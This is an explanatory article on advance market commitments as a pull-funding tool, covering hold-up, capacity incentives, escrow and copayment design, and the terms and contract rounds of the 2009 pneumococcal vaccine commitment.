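# Advance market commitments and guaranteed purchases: paying for results that do not yet exist, from vaccines to AI safety

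## What an advance market commitment is and which problem it solves

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise or buy a product that does not yet exist, from any supplier that delivers it to a stated specification. Economists devised it for vaccines against the diseases of poor countries. In 2005, according to the Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines*, malaria was killing at least a million people a year, most of them children in sub-Saharan Africa. The lowest estimate of the cost of bringing a promising vaccine to market was $300 million, and the most widely used estimate was $802 million. The buyers would be governments, and aid agencies acting for them, in countries where health spending could be as low as $17 per person a year. A company expected those buyers to pay little more than the manufacturing cost, however many lives the vaccine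 saved, so it could earn more by investing elsewhere.

A working group at the Center, a think tank in Washington, outlined an offer that might change the company's mind. Sponsors would fix the price of a course of vaccine (all the doses one person needs) at $15 for the first 200 million courses. The country using the vaccine would pay $1 per course, and the sponsors would add a $14 subsidy called the top-up. This would create a $3 billion market, with the sponsors paying $2.8 billion. In return, the producer would have to keep supplying the same countries after the subsidy ran out, at a capped price of about $1 a course, known as the tail price. If nobody produced a vaccine, the sponsors would owe nothing.

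Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first advance market commitment in 2009, for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. Frontier, a $1.8 billion commitment led by the payments company Stripe, applies a similar model to carbon removal. There are few others, which an August 2026 blog post from the Center for Global Development attributes to high costs, slow design work and a shortage of institutions able to run such schemes.

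### Push funding, pull funding and who bears the risk

Push funding, typically a research grant, pays for inputs such as research or factories, whether or not the work succeeds. With pull funding, a funder promises money in advance and pays it only if somebody delivers a specified result.

If the research fails, the funder loses the money under a grant, but the supplier loses it under a pull promise. The supplier must also find the capital for years of work before any payment arrives. Suppliers charge for carrying that risk. A firm that gives a $100 million project one chance in ten of success needs a reward of at least $1 billion to make the project worth starting, because each success also has to pay for nine failures. Such odds are normal in medicine. For every drug that American regulators approve, a firm typically screens 5,000 to 10,000 compounds and takes about five into clinical testing.

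In exchange, the funder no longer has to predict which laboratory will succeed. A laboratory applying for a grant usually knows more about its own chances than the funder does, and has good reason to sound hopeful. Under a pull promise, it risks its own money on its judgement. For this reason, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, present pull funding as a supplement to push funding. All three had helped to design the 2009 pilot.

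An AMC is one of several pull instruments. Others include prizes, which reward reaching a set goal, and advance purchase agreements, which are contracts with one named supplier for a product not yet approved or made.

| Instrument | Who can earn the money | When the money moves | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant (push) | The applicant the funder picks | Before and during the work | The funder |
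| Prize | Usually the first to reach the goal | Once, when the judges accept the result | Every entrant that fails |
| Advance market commitment | Any supplier that meets the specification | Sale by sale, as users buy | The supplier |
| Advance purchase agreement | One named supplier | On delivery, though some buyers pay part earlier | The supplier, except for what the buyer has prepaid |

The working group insisted that it was proposing a market, not a prize. A prize is simpler because it needs no long contract, but it usually goes to a single winner and doesn't settle the product's later price. Experts expected the first malaria vaccine to work only partly, so rewarding only the first entrant would have removed the incentive to develop better ones. A prize can also go to a product that meets the written rules but disappoints its users. The $1 copayment guards against this. Kremer, Levin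 and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, compare it to a kill switch. If no country wants the vaccine enough to pay its small share, no subsidy is paid, so the supplier is guaranteed a price but not a quantity of sales.

Britain had already tried something closer to an advance purchase agreement. Health officials noticed a rise in meningitis C in 1994, asked the large manufacturers what they were working on, and learned that a vaccine was in early development. They announced in 1996 that they would issue a tender, and in 1999 they asked for 18 million doses. Three companies negotiated separate contracts, on the understanding that the first to market would get the largest share. Wyeth Lederle received its licence in October 1999 and supplied about 10 million doses; Chiron and Baxter followed within nine months with 5 million and 3 million. The price was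 about $21 a dose. The working group credited the guaranteed purchase, along with faster regulatory approval, with bringing the vaccine forward. That is plausible, but the government also supported the clinical trials, which is push funding. Because the research had begun before anyone promised to buy, the case is better evidence that a promise can speed up a product's development than that it can start it.

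### Why markets undersupply some inventions

Rich countries get most of their medicines through a patent-backed market. A patent keeps competitors out for some years, so the firm can charge well above its production cost and recover what it spent on research. For some inventions, firms earn far less this way than the inventions are worth to society.

Part of the problem is that vaccines also benefit people who don't pay for them. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours, for example, but a family or health ministry won't pay the full value of the dose, which includes that protection.

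Another difficulty is that once one firm has developed a vaccine, others can copy it without paying for the research, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. Patents are supposed to prevent this, but poor countries often decline to enforce them in order to keep medicines cheap, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of *Strong Medicine*, a 2004 book by Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster. Stricter enforcement would reward the inventor with a high price, but that price would also keep the medicine from people who cannot pay it. Kremer says in *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World*, an interview with Chicago Policy Review, that governments trade innovation against access so long as they only adjust the strength of patents. An AMC is meant to serve both by paying the inventor a high price and charging the user a low one.

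Some buyers are also strong enough to dictate the price. Public health authorities, or UNICEF on their behalf, buy most of the vaccines that developing countries use, and they had become used to paying pennies per dose. Their tenders often did not commit them to buying the quantity they had asked for.

Political pressure also limits what a developer can charge, especially in a crisis, when a high price for a life-saving product looks like profiteering. "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS," one senior industry executive said, explaining that the company would have to give it away. A government can also issue a compulsory licence, which lets other firms make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers paid $6 to $40 per course of vaccine, while by one estimate the capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth about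 $5,800 per course to the world.

The working group reported that 1,223 new chemical entities reached the market between 1975 and 1997. Of these, 13 were specifically for tropical diseases, and only four of those came from the pharmaceutical industry's own targeted research. Poverty alone would explain much of this shortage, but not why a firm would hesitate even when a rich donor is ready to pay.

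### Hold-up

The reason is hold-up, a buyer's power to force the price down once the supplier has made an investment it cannot undo. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $200 million, will produce 50 million courses over its life, and uses $2 of labour and materials for each. Building the factory adds $4 to the cost of each course, so the firm breaks even at $6. A health agency that values each course at $30 says it will pay $7, and the firm builds the factory.

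The firm can't recover the $200 million, so any price above $2 is better than leaving the plant idle. The agency has other needs to fund and offers $3. The firm accepts, earns $50 million over its running costs, and loses $150 million overall. This can happen without any greed at the agency, since its officials are doing their job when they stretch a health budget as far as it will go.

A firm that expects this does not build the plant, or builds a smaller one. The agency then goes without a vaccine that was worth $30 to it and that it could have bought for $7. If the agency had signed a contract before construction committing it to pay $7, the firm would have made a profit of $50 million and the agency would have had its vaccine. The promise has to be binding because the agency's incentive to break it is strongest just after the firm has spent the money.

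Setting money aside is not enough. In the early 2000s the United States Congress authorised nearly $6 billion through Project Bioshield to buy drugs, vaccines and diagnostics against bioterrorism. The law set no prices, so the government could still have bargained with a firm that succeeded, and the authority lapsed after five years, probably less time than the products needed. The working group interviewed drug and biotechnology companies, which favoured creating a market but widely felt that the law had not gone far enough.

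The group proposed a contract enforceable in court, with an independent committee to judge whether a vaccine met the specification. The committee could relax the technical requirements, but it could not tighten them after the offer had gone out unless circumstances changed drastically.

### From a proposal in 2000 to draft contracts in 2005

Kremer, an economist then at Harvard who later won a Nobel prize, first worked out the idea in two papers on creating markets for vaccines. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II*, Kremer (2000) suggested that donors pledge about $250 million a year for each vaccine over ten years, and estimated that the purchases would cost roughly $10 per year of life saved. The design already included the copayment. Since nobody knew what price would persuade firms to do the research, donors could start with a modest offer and raise it if research did not follow,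 though a firm that expects a better offer has some reason to wait.

Kremer and Glennerster extended the argument in *Strong Medicine* (2004). They chose vaccines because delivering a vaccine requires far less of a health system than delivering a course of drugs. They admitted that no government had taken up their plan, and suggested that drug companies were not pressing for it because they already received research subsidies that did not depend on results. A review in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* found the economics convincing but the plan for winning over governments much less so.

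The working group, which Kremer chaired with Ruth Levine and Alice Albright, tried to close that gap. Its economists, lawyers and public health specialists spent two years turning the proposal into draft contract terms. They chose $3 billion per disease because that was roughly what a new medicine earned in rich countries. They calculated that with a commitment of that size, a malaria vaccine would cost less than $15 per year of healthy life saved, against $19 to $85 for bednets. The comparison slightly favors the vaccine because it had not yet been developed.

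Light (2005) wrote in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* that the group had given governments and foundations "poor advice", and Kremer and his co-authors later listed the paper among critiques of the high cost of such programmes. The G7 finance ministers, however, agreed in June 2005 that AMCs were potentially a powerful mechanism, according to the Center for Global Development's *Advance Market Commitment* page.

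### Close and distant targets

A target is technologically distant if it still needs substantial research, and technologically close if the product is nearly finished. In 2005 a malaria vaccine was a distant target, while vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children, and pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, were close. The working group wanted commitments for both kinds of target, but the money serves a different purpose in each.

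When the target product is still distant, an advance market commitment must encourage research. The funder cannot tell which approach will work, so the offer has to be open to everyone and large enough to cover the cost of research as well as production. The working group cited a study in which a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to a 4–6% increase in the number of new drugs in it. That finding comes from ordinary drug markets and applies to a donor's promise only if firms believe the promise. Small biotechnology companies cannot wait ten years for a payment, so the group expected them to sell their early discoveries to larger firms seeking the final reward, as they do for medicines sold in rich countries. The copayment matters most for distant targets, because nobody can fully specify a product that is a decade away.

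Finished research does not guarantee supply. A vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, has existed since the late 1980s and almost eliminated the disease in rich countries. Fifteen years later, fewer than 15% of children in the poorest countries were receiving it. When a product is this close to ready, the commitment must get firms to build factories. The funder already knows from published trials whether the product works, but only the firm knows its production costs. The likely suppliers are few, so the sponsors can sign contracts with specific firms. Kremer, Levin and Snyder show formally that a single supplier offered a flat subsidy per dose can build a small plant and still collect the whole fund slowly, so sponsors need to set the terms carefully.

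The 2009 pilot had a close target. The same economists suspect that distant targets would bring larger benefits overall, but that politics favours close ones. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder, and a politician gains little from a vaccine that arrives one or two elections later.

### Capacity, and building before the answer is known

Capacity is the rate at which a manufacturer can make a product, usually measured for vaccines in courses per year. It determines how long people wait. A plant that makes 100 million courses a year would take six years to supply 600 million people, while three such plants would take two. Capacity is also slow to create. The working group put the lead time for large-scale vaccine manufacturing at up to six years.

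A cautious firm waits for the trial results before it builds a factory. If the trials take two years and the factory another two, large deliveries begin after four years. This is consistent with the normal pace Kremer described, at least three to four years from first tests to large scale. If the firm builds during the trials, deliveries can begin after two years. Production capacity built before anyone knows whether the product works is called at-risk capacity.

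The public gets most of the benefit of the time saved, but the firm bears the risk. Its vaccine may fail, leaving it with a plant it cannot use. BloombergQuint's *Pay Attention to Nobel Laureate Michael Kremer on the Pandemic* points out that a rival may also take part of the market, or governments may pay too little to cover the cost. Kremer thought in 2020 that companies would not build on the scale society needed without intervention. An AMC can get them to do so only if the payment promised for success is large enough to make up for the plants that turn out to be useless. With push funding, the funder instead pays for the factory directly and accepts that it may never make a usable dose.

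## How the promise changes what a supplier invests

A large fund alone does not persuade a firm to build a large factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (working paper 2020, *Management Science* 2022), by Kremer and colleagues, presents the first formal model of an AMC. In the model, a firm with no competitors may build no more capacity than it would have built without the money. Whether a commitment adds capacity depends on what the firm must do to collect the money and on the bargaining after the factory is built.

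### The firm, the country and the donor

The model has three players: a firm, a poor country and a donor. The country gains a health benefit of B(q) in a year when q of its people receive the vaccine. Each extra course adds to the benefit, but by less than the one before. The country cannot pay at first, so the donor buys on its behalf. The donor values each dollar of health benefit at α dollars, where α lies between 0 and 1. Its gain in a year is αB(q) minus what it spends. It will pay at most α times the added benefit for one more course, and this maximum falls as the quantity rises.

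The firm has three costs: R for research before there is any product, K for each unit of yearly capacity, and c for each course it makes. It cannot recover what it has spent on research or the factory. To compare the factory's cost with yearly sales, the model converts K into a yearly financing charge, κ, which is K multiplied by the interest rate.

The donor first announces the terms of the AMC, and the firm then invests. After that, the two bargain over how much vaccine the firm will supply in all future years, and at what price. The firm's bargaining weight, β, is the share of the gains from the deal that it keeps, and the donor keeps the rest. If they cannot agree, the firm sells nothing and the donor gets no vaccine. An AMC changes the total gains to be divided, but the two still bargain over them.

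### Why a firm that bargains later builds too little

For a technologically close product, the firm has already spent R, so it only has to decide how much capacity to build. A donor that owned the firm would add capacity until the value of the last course equalled its cost, c + κ. An independent firm pays all of κ for an extra unit of capacity but keeps only a share β of the resulting gain, so it stops building when the last course is worth c + κ/β to the donor. If the firm keeps half the gains, it chooses capacity as if capacity cost twice as much, and if it keeps a tenth, ten times as much.

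To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the first course is worth $12 to the donor, and the value of an additional course falls by $1 for every 25 million courses supplied a year. Each course costs $2 to make, and financing the capacity costs another $2 per course. A donor that owned the factory would build capacity for 200 million courses a year, at which point the last course is worth $4. A firm that keeps a quarter of the gains would stop at 50 million, where the last course is still worth $10.

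This firm sells at $4.25 a course, covers its costs and makes $12.5 million a year, whereas the firm in the earlier example lost money after building a factory on a verbal promise. But 150 million people a year go without a vaccine that the donor valued at more than its cost. This shortfall disappears when β is close to 1, and the firm builds nothing when β is close to 0.

### A fixed fund that pays a subsidy per dose

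In the original design, the donor puts a sum F into escrow, an account reserved for a single purpose. The firm receives a subsidy from this account for each dose it sells until the account is empty. Any interest stays in the account.

Extra capacity now lets the firm sell more subsidised doses each year, but it also empties the account sooner. For a monopolist these two effects on income cancel exactly, because money left in the account grows at the same rate as money the firm has banked. With a fund of $1.5 billion, a subsidy of $3.50 a dose and an interest rate of 5%, the fund lasts 4.8 years at 100 million doses a year and 2.3 years at 200 million. The payments have a present value of $1.5 billion either way. After the bargaining the firm keeps βF of this, whatever the size of its factory, so it has no reason to build a bigger one.

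If the fund earns no interest for the people bargaining over it, waiting costs them a little. For example, with the same fund and subsidy, a supplier with capacity for 100 million doses a year collects $350 million a year for a little over four years, which is worth about $1.35 billion today at a 5% discount rate. With capacity for 200 million doses, it collects $700 million a year for a little over two years, worth about $1.42 billion. Doubling capacity adds only $72 million in present value.

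The extra subsidy for a second 100 million doses would not pay for the factory capacity to make them. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) calculated in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Singapore cost about $1.40 for each dose of yearly capacity. At that rate, the additional capacity would cost $140 million to build, about twice the extra subsidy. They suspected that the full cost to a firm was higher, because a company with spare capacity loses bargaining power with its richer customers. They used $4 a dose in their simulations.

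The AMC also adds nothing if the interest goes back to the donor that does the bargaining, because each dollar of subsidy paid to the firm costs that donor a dollar of interest. Capacity rises only if the interest goes to somebody outside the negotiation. Both sides then want to get the money out of the account quickly, and a bigger factory lets them do that. In the 2009 pilot, the donors kept the interest, while Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, handled the purchasing.

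### Tying the money to capacity

One remedy is to make the fund so large that it never runs out. Selling more this year then does not reduce the subsidy available next year, so the firm has a reason to expand. But few donors can promise to pay forever, because budget rules forbid it and health needs change.

A supply commitment achieves the same result with a subsidy that ends. The donor sets a yearly target, and a firm that promises a given fraction of the target can draw at most that fraction of the fund. In the $1.5 billion illustration, with a target of 200 million doses a year, a firm that supplies 100 million a year can collect $750 million and one that supplies 200 million a year can collect $1.5 billion. The subsidy lasts just over two years in both cases, because the firm's share grows in proportion to its output. After discounting, the second 100 million doses a year earn the firm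 about $711 million, roughly ten times as much as without the commitment.

Snyder and colleagues simulated how much capacity a single supplier would build, using round numbers taken from the pneumococcal market. The supplier built capacity for 200 million doses a year when its share of the fund depended on how much it supplied, but only 55 million when its share did not. Removing that link cut the net social benefit, meaning the value of the health gains minus all payments to manufacturers, from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion.

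These figures come with two cautions. Snyder, Berndt, Kremer and Levin all sat on the expert group that recommended the supply commitment for the pilot, so their theory supports advice they had already given. The real suppliers also behaved differently from the simulated one. The first two manufacturers together promised only 30% of the target, and Snyder and colleagues could not find out whether the companies or Gavi had held back.

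Even in theory, a supply commitment produces less than the ideal capacity. The donor is in effect buying capacity at a single price per unit, and buying more units raises the price of all of them, so like any large buyer in that position, it saves money by buying somewhat less. Sometimes the donor does best to offer nothing. If the firm in the invented example kept half the gains instead of a quarter, it would build capacity for 150 million courses without help, and no supply commitment would be worth the donor's money.

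A forcing contract removes this problem because the donor names the ideal quantity and pays nothing unless the firm produces it. The payment only has to leave the firm as well off as it would have been without an AMC. The table applies each design to the invented example, with the fund expressed as the annual income it would yield.

| Arrangement | Capacity (million courses a year) | Yearly value of the fund ($ million) | Firm's yearly profit ($ million) |
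|---|---|---|---|
| No AMC | 50 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Subsidy per course from a fund that keeps its interest | 50 | 450 | 125 |
| Best supply commitment | 160 | 704 | 128 |
| Forcing contract | 200 | 450 | 12.5 |

A payment of $450 million a year can buy no capacity or the ideal capacity, depending on the contract. The forcing contract also costs less than the supply commitment and delivers more, because it leaves the firm no surplus.

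A donor that pays for a factory must guard against a firm that takes the payment and then sells the building for another purpose, or builds a shoddy one and abandons it. Paying for output avoids that problem, but the donor still has to know the firm's costs and bargaining strength to set the right quantity and price. If an all-or-nothing offer is not quite generous enough, the firm produces nothing. Supply commitments can fail in a similar way. When Snyder and colleagues raised the fixed cost of capacity from $4 to $10 a dose, their simulated firm rejected the supply commitment, while the weaker per-dose subsidy still produced 32 million doses a year.

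Kremer and colleagues identify two further ways to increase capacity, both of which reduce the firm's incentive to keep vaccine scarce. A donor that is short of vaccine will pay more for each course, so a firm can raise its price by building less capacity. A price cap over the whole life of the contract removes that gain. The firm could still threaten to withhold supply until the donor lifts the cap, so the contract must also require it to deliver a stated quantity.

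The other way is to choose a negotiator who values the vaccine less, because the firm then gains less from scarcity. If one organisation pays into the fund and another, which cares equally about the health benefit, negotiates, the distortion left under the best perpetual subsidy falls by half. It is odd to recommend that the partner who cares least should negotiate. The recommendation also assumes that the partners have already agreed on a good contract, which an indifferent negotiator might not have helped to write.

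### More than one supplier

Competition weakens hold-up even without an AMC. In the model, two or more competing firms build more total capacity than a monopolist would, but adding another firm does not always increase the total. Kremer and colleagues constructed a case in which moving from two firms to three reduces capacity, and showed that this cannot happen if the donor's willingness to pay falls in a straight line.

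It is less clear whether competition makes the simple per-dose subsidy effective, though it does in simulations by Snyder and colleagues. When the full fund is open to every supplier, one supplier builds capacity for 55 million doses a year, two for 187 million and three for the full 200 million, because the firms race to draw on the fund before their rivals empty it.

In the formal model, an interest-bearing fund adds no capacity, however many firms take part. This is because the model divides the gains by giving each firm its Shapley value, the average of what the firm adds to the group over all the orders in which the players might join. Once the donor has one supplier, the two can already draw out the entire fund. A second supplier adds vaccine but no extra subsidy, so its reward from the fund does not depend on its capacity.

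How the promise affects investment depends on whether suppliers race for the money or negotiate over it. A funder doesn't need to guess which they will do if the deal includes a supply commitment, which raises capacity in the formal model for any number of firms. This mattered for the pilot because its designers feared that only one manufacturer would have costs low enough to take part.

The sponsors must also decide whether they want several suppliers. Competition holds down prices in the long run and protects buyers if one factory fails. But if the product does not yet exist, reserving money for later entrants reduces what the first inventor can earn. *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (Kremer 2001), the published version of the 2000 proposal, favoured giving the first inventor exclusive rights to sales under the programme unless a later vaccine was clinically superior. American law already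 applied this rule to drugs for rare diseases. A price cap would then have to hold down prices in place of competition, and penalty clauses would have to deter interruptions in supply. Both are difficult to write into a contract that runs for decades.

### Costs that only the firm knows

The discussion so far has assumed that the donor knows what a course costs to make. But the pilot's expert group could not narrow the range of plausible production costs very far, even after interviewing people in the industry, hiring consultants and questioning its own experts.

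Kremer and colleagues add this problem to the model by letting the firm's production cost be either low or high, with only the firm knowing which. If the donor simply asked, the firm would always claim a high cost, since a high-cost firm needs more money. The donor can instead let the firm choose between two forcing contracts, one with a large quantity meant for a low-cost firm and one with a smaller quantity meant for a high-cost firm. The smaller quantity is set below the ideal to make that contract less attractive to a low-cost firm tempted to exaggerate its cost.

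A donor that doesn't know the firm's costs loses in two ways. If costs are high, it gets too little vaccine. If they are low, the firm makes more profit than it needed to take part. The more likely the donor thinks low costs are, the further it cuts the quantity it buys from a high-cost firm. The problem disappears if the firm has strong bargaining power, because such a firm would do well without an AMC, so the payment needed to get a low-cost firm to sign already exceeds anything it could gain by lying about its costs.

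Once a supplier's true cost becomes public, critics can call its extra profit a giveaway, as they did after the pilot. The profit may have been unnecessary in hindsight, but the donor did not know the cost when it made the offer. It could have saved the money only by offering less generous terms, which would have led a high-cost firm to supply less vaccine or refuse to take part.

When a product is valuable, paying too little to get a supplier to participate does more harm than paying too much. Snyder and colleagues modeled a single supplier whose production cost could fall anywhere between $3.00 and $4.00 a dose. With a tail price of $3.50, the supplier refused whenever its cost reached $3.80, so supply averaged 164 million doses. Raising the tail price to $3.75 led the supplier to participate at every cost in that range and increased the net benefit from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion.

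Kremer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their shorter 2020 account, calculating that a price of $3.50 a dose was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. The percentage depends on what else the donor could have done with the savings. The case for the higher price is also weaker when the product is less valuable. When Snyder and colleagues cut the assumed health benefit from $8.50 to $5 a dose, the net benefit of their best design dropped from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion, so a donor would lose much less if the firms refused a low price.

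### Products that still need research

The per-dose subsidy that does not increase capacity can still pay for research. Starting a research project is a yes-or-no choice, so the firm considers only whether the total reward covers the total cost, even if a larger factory would not raise that reward.

Suppose the research in the invented example would cost $100 million a year to finance. The firm expects to make $12.5 million a year without help, so it is short by $87.5 million. Since it keeps only a quarter of any fund after bargaining, the fund must be worth $350 million a year to make the research worthwhile. The donor recovers the other three quarters through lower payments to the firm elsewhere in the deal. Yet when the vaccine arrives, the firm will still build capacity for only 50 million courses. A donor that wants the vaccine to be invented and enough of it to be made has to make the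 fund large and tie it to supply.

Commissioning a product that is far from production has one advantage for the donor. Ten years before production, neither the firm nor the donor knows what manufacturing will cost, so the donor need not pay extra to make the firm reveal what it knows. In the model, this saving can be larger than the donor's share of the research costs, so a distant product can be cheaper to commission than one close to production.

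There is some reason to doubt that conclusion, because the model assumes that a firm that spends R is certain to get a working vaccine. Real research often fails, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter paper that for distant products, the firm's private knowledge is about its chance of success. The model therefore cannot show how a funder should divide its money between push and pull when success is uncertain.

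### Escrow and what makes the promise credible

All of these results assume that the donor cannot take its money back. In the model, if the donor could spend the fund on something else, each dollar of subsidy would cost it a dollar, and it would press for a price one dollar lower to compensate. The firm would foresee this, so the subsidy would add nothing to its incentive to invest. Money locked in escrow has no other use, so the donor does not resist spending it. The escrow must also hold if the donor and the account manager agree to redirect the money. Giving the firm a right to sue would deter them from doing so.

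Kremer's 2001 paper had argued that a separate account was unnecessary because American courts had treated publicly advertised contests as binding contracts. A sponsor breached the contract if it changed the rules after a contestant had met them, and an independent judge's decision stood unless the judge had acted in bad faith. If the sponsor was solvent and the contract well drafted, the firm could rely on being paid.

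These positions conflict less than they seem to. In the 2001 scheme, the contract sets a minimum price in advance and judges decide only whether the vaccine qualifies, so there is little left to bargain over. In the later model, the two sides bargain anyway, and the escrow matters because it changes what each gives up by refusing a deal. A funder that can write a complete contract therefore mainly needs to be solvent and open to a lawsuit, while one that expects to negotiate after the product arrives should put the money in escrow first.

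Even a binding contract leaves room for interpretation. After a firm had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, the judges might offer a price that covered only manufacturing, or keep asking for more trials. Kremer proposed giving the judges long terms, like those of central bankers, to protect them from political pressure, and appointing some former industry employees. Those running a programme that covered several diseases would have a further reason to treat each developer fairly, since firms working on later vaccines would be watching.

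The pilot's funding arrangement fell between a simple promise and a full deposit. According to Gavi, the donors paid the World Bank's lending arm either on a fixed schedule or as demand arose. The Bank held the money on its own balance sheet and set it aside for the commitment.

This protected the subsidy but not the rest of the revenue. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if manufacturers supplied the full 200 million doses for ten years, Gavi would have to find another $6.3 billion, four times the size of the donors' fund, to pay the vaccine's basic price (the tail price). They thought doubts about Gavi's ability to pay might be the largest source of uncertainty for suppliers, and suggested that future programmes set aside money for the tail price too. That would make the promise more credible but far more expensive to launch.

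### The copayment as a market test

Locking the money away creates a new danger when nobody can fully specify the product in advance. Suppose the firm can either spend R on a useful vaccine or spend nothing and produce a useless one that meets the written requirements. Even if the donor could reject the useless vaccine, it would have a reason to accept it, because its money is stuck in escrow and a sham purchase would release it. The firm and the donor would both gain by completing the sale and dividing the fund, with βF going to one and (1 − β)F to the other.

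A firm that expects this collects βF whether or not it does the research, so the fund gives it no reason to do any. With the copayment, the country refuses to pay for a useless vaccine because it would get neither a health benefit nor a share of the fund, and its refusal blocks the subsidy. The firm then earns βF only by making something the country wants. In the model, even a tiny copayment is enough.

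Kremer's 2001 paper gives examples of what a specification might miss. A vaccine that works only after ten precisely timed doses might suit the American military but be useless to a rural clinic. A malaria vaccine with short-lived protection might interfere with naturally acquired immunity, and so only postpone deaths. Stricter rules would only partly solve the problem, because they can also exclude good products. If the rules required 90% protection against every strain, a firm might abandon a candidate likely to give 99% protection against most strains and 85% against the others.

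The test works only if the officials deciding for the country act in its interest. Since the country pays a small part of the price, an official might accept a poor vaccine in return for a bribe. A company could also influence the decision less visibly by offering the health ministry a discount on an antibiotic. Kremer's main safeguard was to keep the technical requirements, which a vaccine would have to meet first. He also suggested giving each country its own account within the programme, so that money spent on a mediocre vaccine would not be available for a better one later.

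The veto also has drawbacks. If the country joins the negotiations between the firm and the donor, it can demand a share of the subsidy in return for releasing it, which creates a second hold-up problem and reduces the firm's incentive to build. A copayment that is too high can also keep a good vaccine out of use. In 2001 Kremer wanted copayments to rise with national income and be set just below what each country was willing to pay, because they add to the supplier's reward. The 2020 papers lean towards lower copayments for the same reason that they favour generous prices: the donor saves little by asking the country to pay more, and children go unvaccinated if it refuses.

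Suppliers also worry that countries will refuse the vaccine. Snyder and colleagues simulated a market in which countries were equally likely to want all 200 million doses or none. In that market, the firm would not risk building any capacity under the supply commitment. A modest purchase guarantee restored the full 200 million. It required the buyer to take 20% of the promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, regardless of demand. This is a sensible division of risk for a product close to market. Its quality is already known, so the manufacturer can do little to raise demand, while donors and Gavi can help countries prepare for the vaccine.

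Under other conditions, a guarantee can backfire. Kremer and colleagues found that adding one to a temporary per-dose subsidy can leave capacity lower than with no AMC. The guarantee lets the firm sell without the donor's consent, but it also ensures that the donor receives vaccine paid for from escrow even if negotiations fail. If the firm has little bargaining power, this improves the donor's position more than the firm's. For a distant product, a guarantee to buy regardless of demand would also remove the country's power to refuse.

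## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment, its terms and its results

The pilot's designers could guarantee some purchases because they had chosen a vaccine that was nearly finished. Early interest had centred on malaria, but Snyder and colleagues explain that the focus moved to pneumococcal disease because it was killing more than 800,000 children under five each year and because a commitment could show results quickly. The drug company Wyeth had sold a vaccine against seven strains of the bacterium since 2000. Other strains, rare in rich countries, caused 12–25% of serious infections in poor ones. Two broader vaccines were already in late-stage development, a ten-strain one from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and a thirteen-strain one from Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought.

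The sponsors pledged $1.5 billion in February 2007. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. They signed the legal agreements in June 2009. By then European regulators had approved GSK's vaccine. Soon after that approval, the company opened its Singapore factory, which cost $411 million and could make 300 million doses a year. GSK must have started building well before the commitment became binding, though the 2007 pledge may have influenced its plans.

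### The terms

Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The donors' fund added a top-up of $3.50 on each manufacturer's early doses, for a total of $7. Each firm's share of the fund depended on how much it promised towards a target of 200 million doses a year, so that no firm could collect the whole fund with a small factory. GSK first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, and could therefore draw $225 million. That paid the top-up on about 64 million doses, 21% of the 300 million in the contract, and the rest sold for the contract price alone. Averaged over all 300 million doses, the top-up was 75 cents a dose.

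Manufacturers carried most of the risk that demand would be weak. They had to deliver up to the promised quantity whenever countries asked for it, but Gavi was free to buy less. The purchase guarantee covered three years but totaled less than half of one year's supply. Donor default was a smaller risk. According to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019, the World Bank had agreed to pay on schedule whether or not the donors paid the Bank.

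Gavi paid the tail price from its ordinary budget, apart from a copayment of 20 cents a dose in the poorest countries. The offer was open to 73 countries with low incomes. Each also had to reach at least 70% of its infants with the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, a sign that its clinics could deliver another one. Countries that later became too rich for Gavi's support kept access to the tail price but had to pay all of it themselves.

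To earn the top-up, a vaccine had to match a target product profile, a list of minimum requirements for features such as the strains it covered and its packaging. An Independent Assessment Committee approved the profile, decided which vaccines met it, and could rule that the long-term price needed adjusting. Its members were experts in fields such as public health, vaccine manufacturing, contract law and health economics. The vaccine also needed prequalification from the World Health Organization (WHO), a check on quality and safety that UN agencies rely on when they buy vaccines.

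The committee's decisions seem to have been easy. It accepted Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2010, one day after the WHO prequalified it, and took five weeks to decide on GSK's. Specialists already knew what made a pneumococcal vaccine good, and the WHO already had a procedure for examining one. The profile did have some effect, since it excluded Wyeth's older vaccine. Gambia and Rwanda, which had started with donated doses of the older vaccine in 2009, switched to Pfizer's broader version in 2011.

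### Five rounds of contracts

UNICEF, which bought the vaccine for Gavi, received four offers in its first tender. It signed with GSK and Pfizer in March 2010 because theirs were the only products the WHO had accepted for review. In later rounds it contracted for less vaccine than the forecast demand, to keep part of the fund for new suppliers that might bring prices down.

| Signed | Supplier | Doses promised a year (millions) | Share of the fund ($ million) | Tail price at signing |
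|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 | 225 | $3.50 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 | 225 | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 | 135 | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 | 135 | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 | 180 | $3.40 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 | 195 | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 | 142.5 | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 | 75 | $2.00 |

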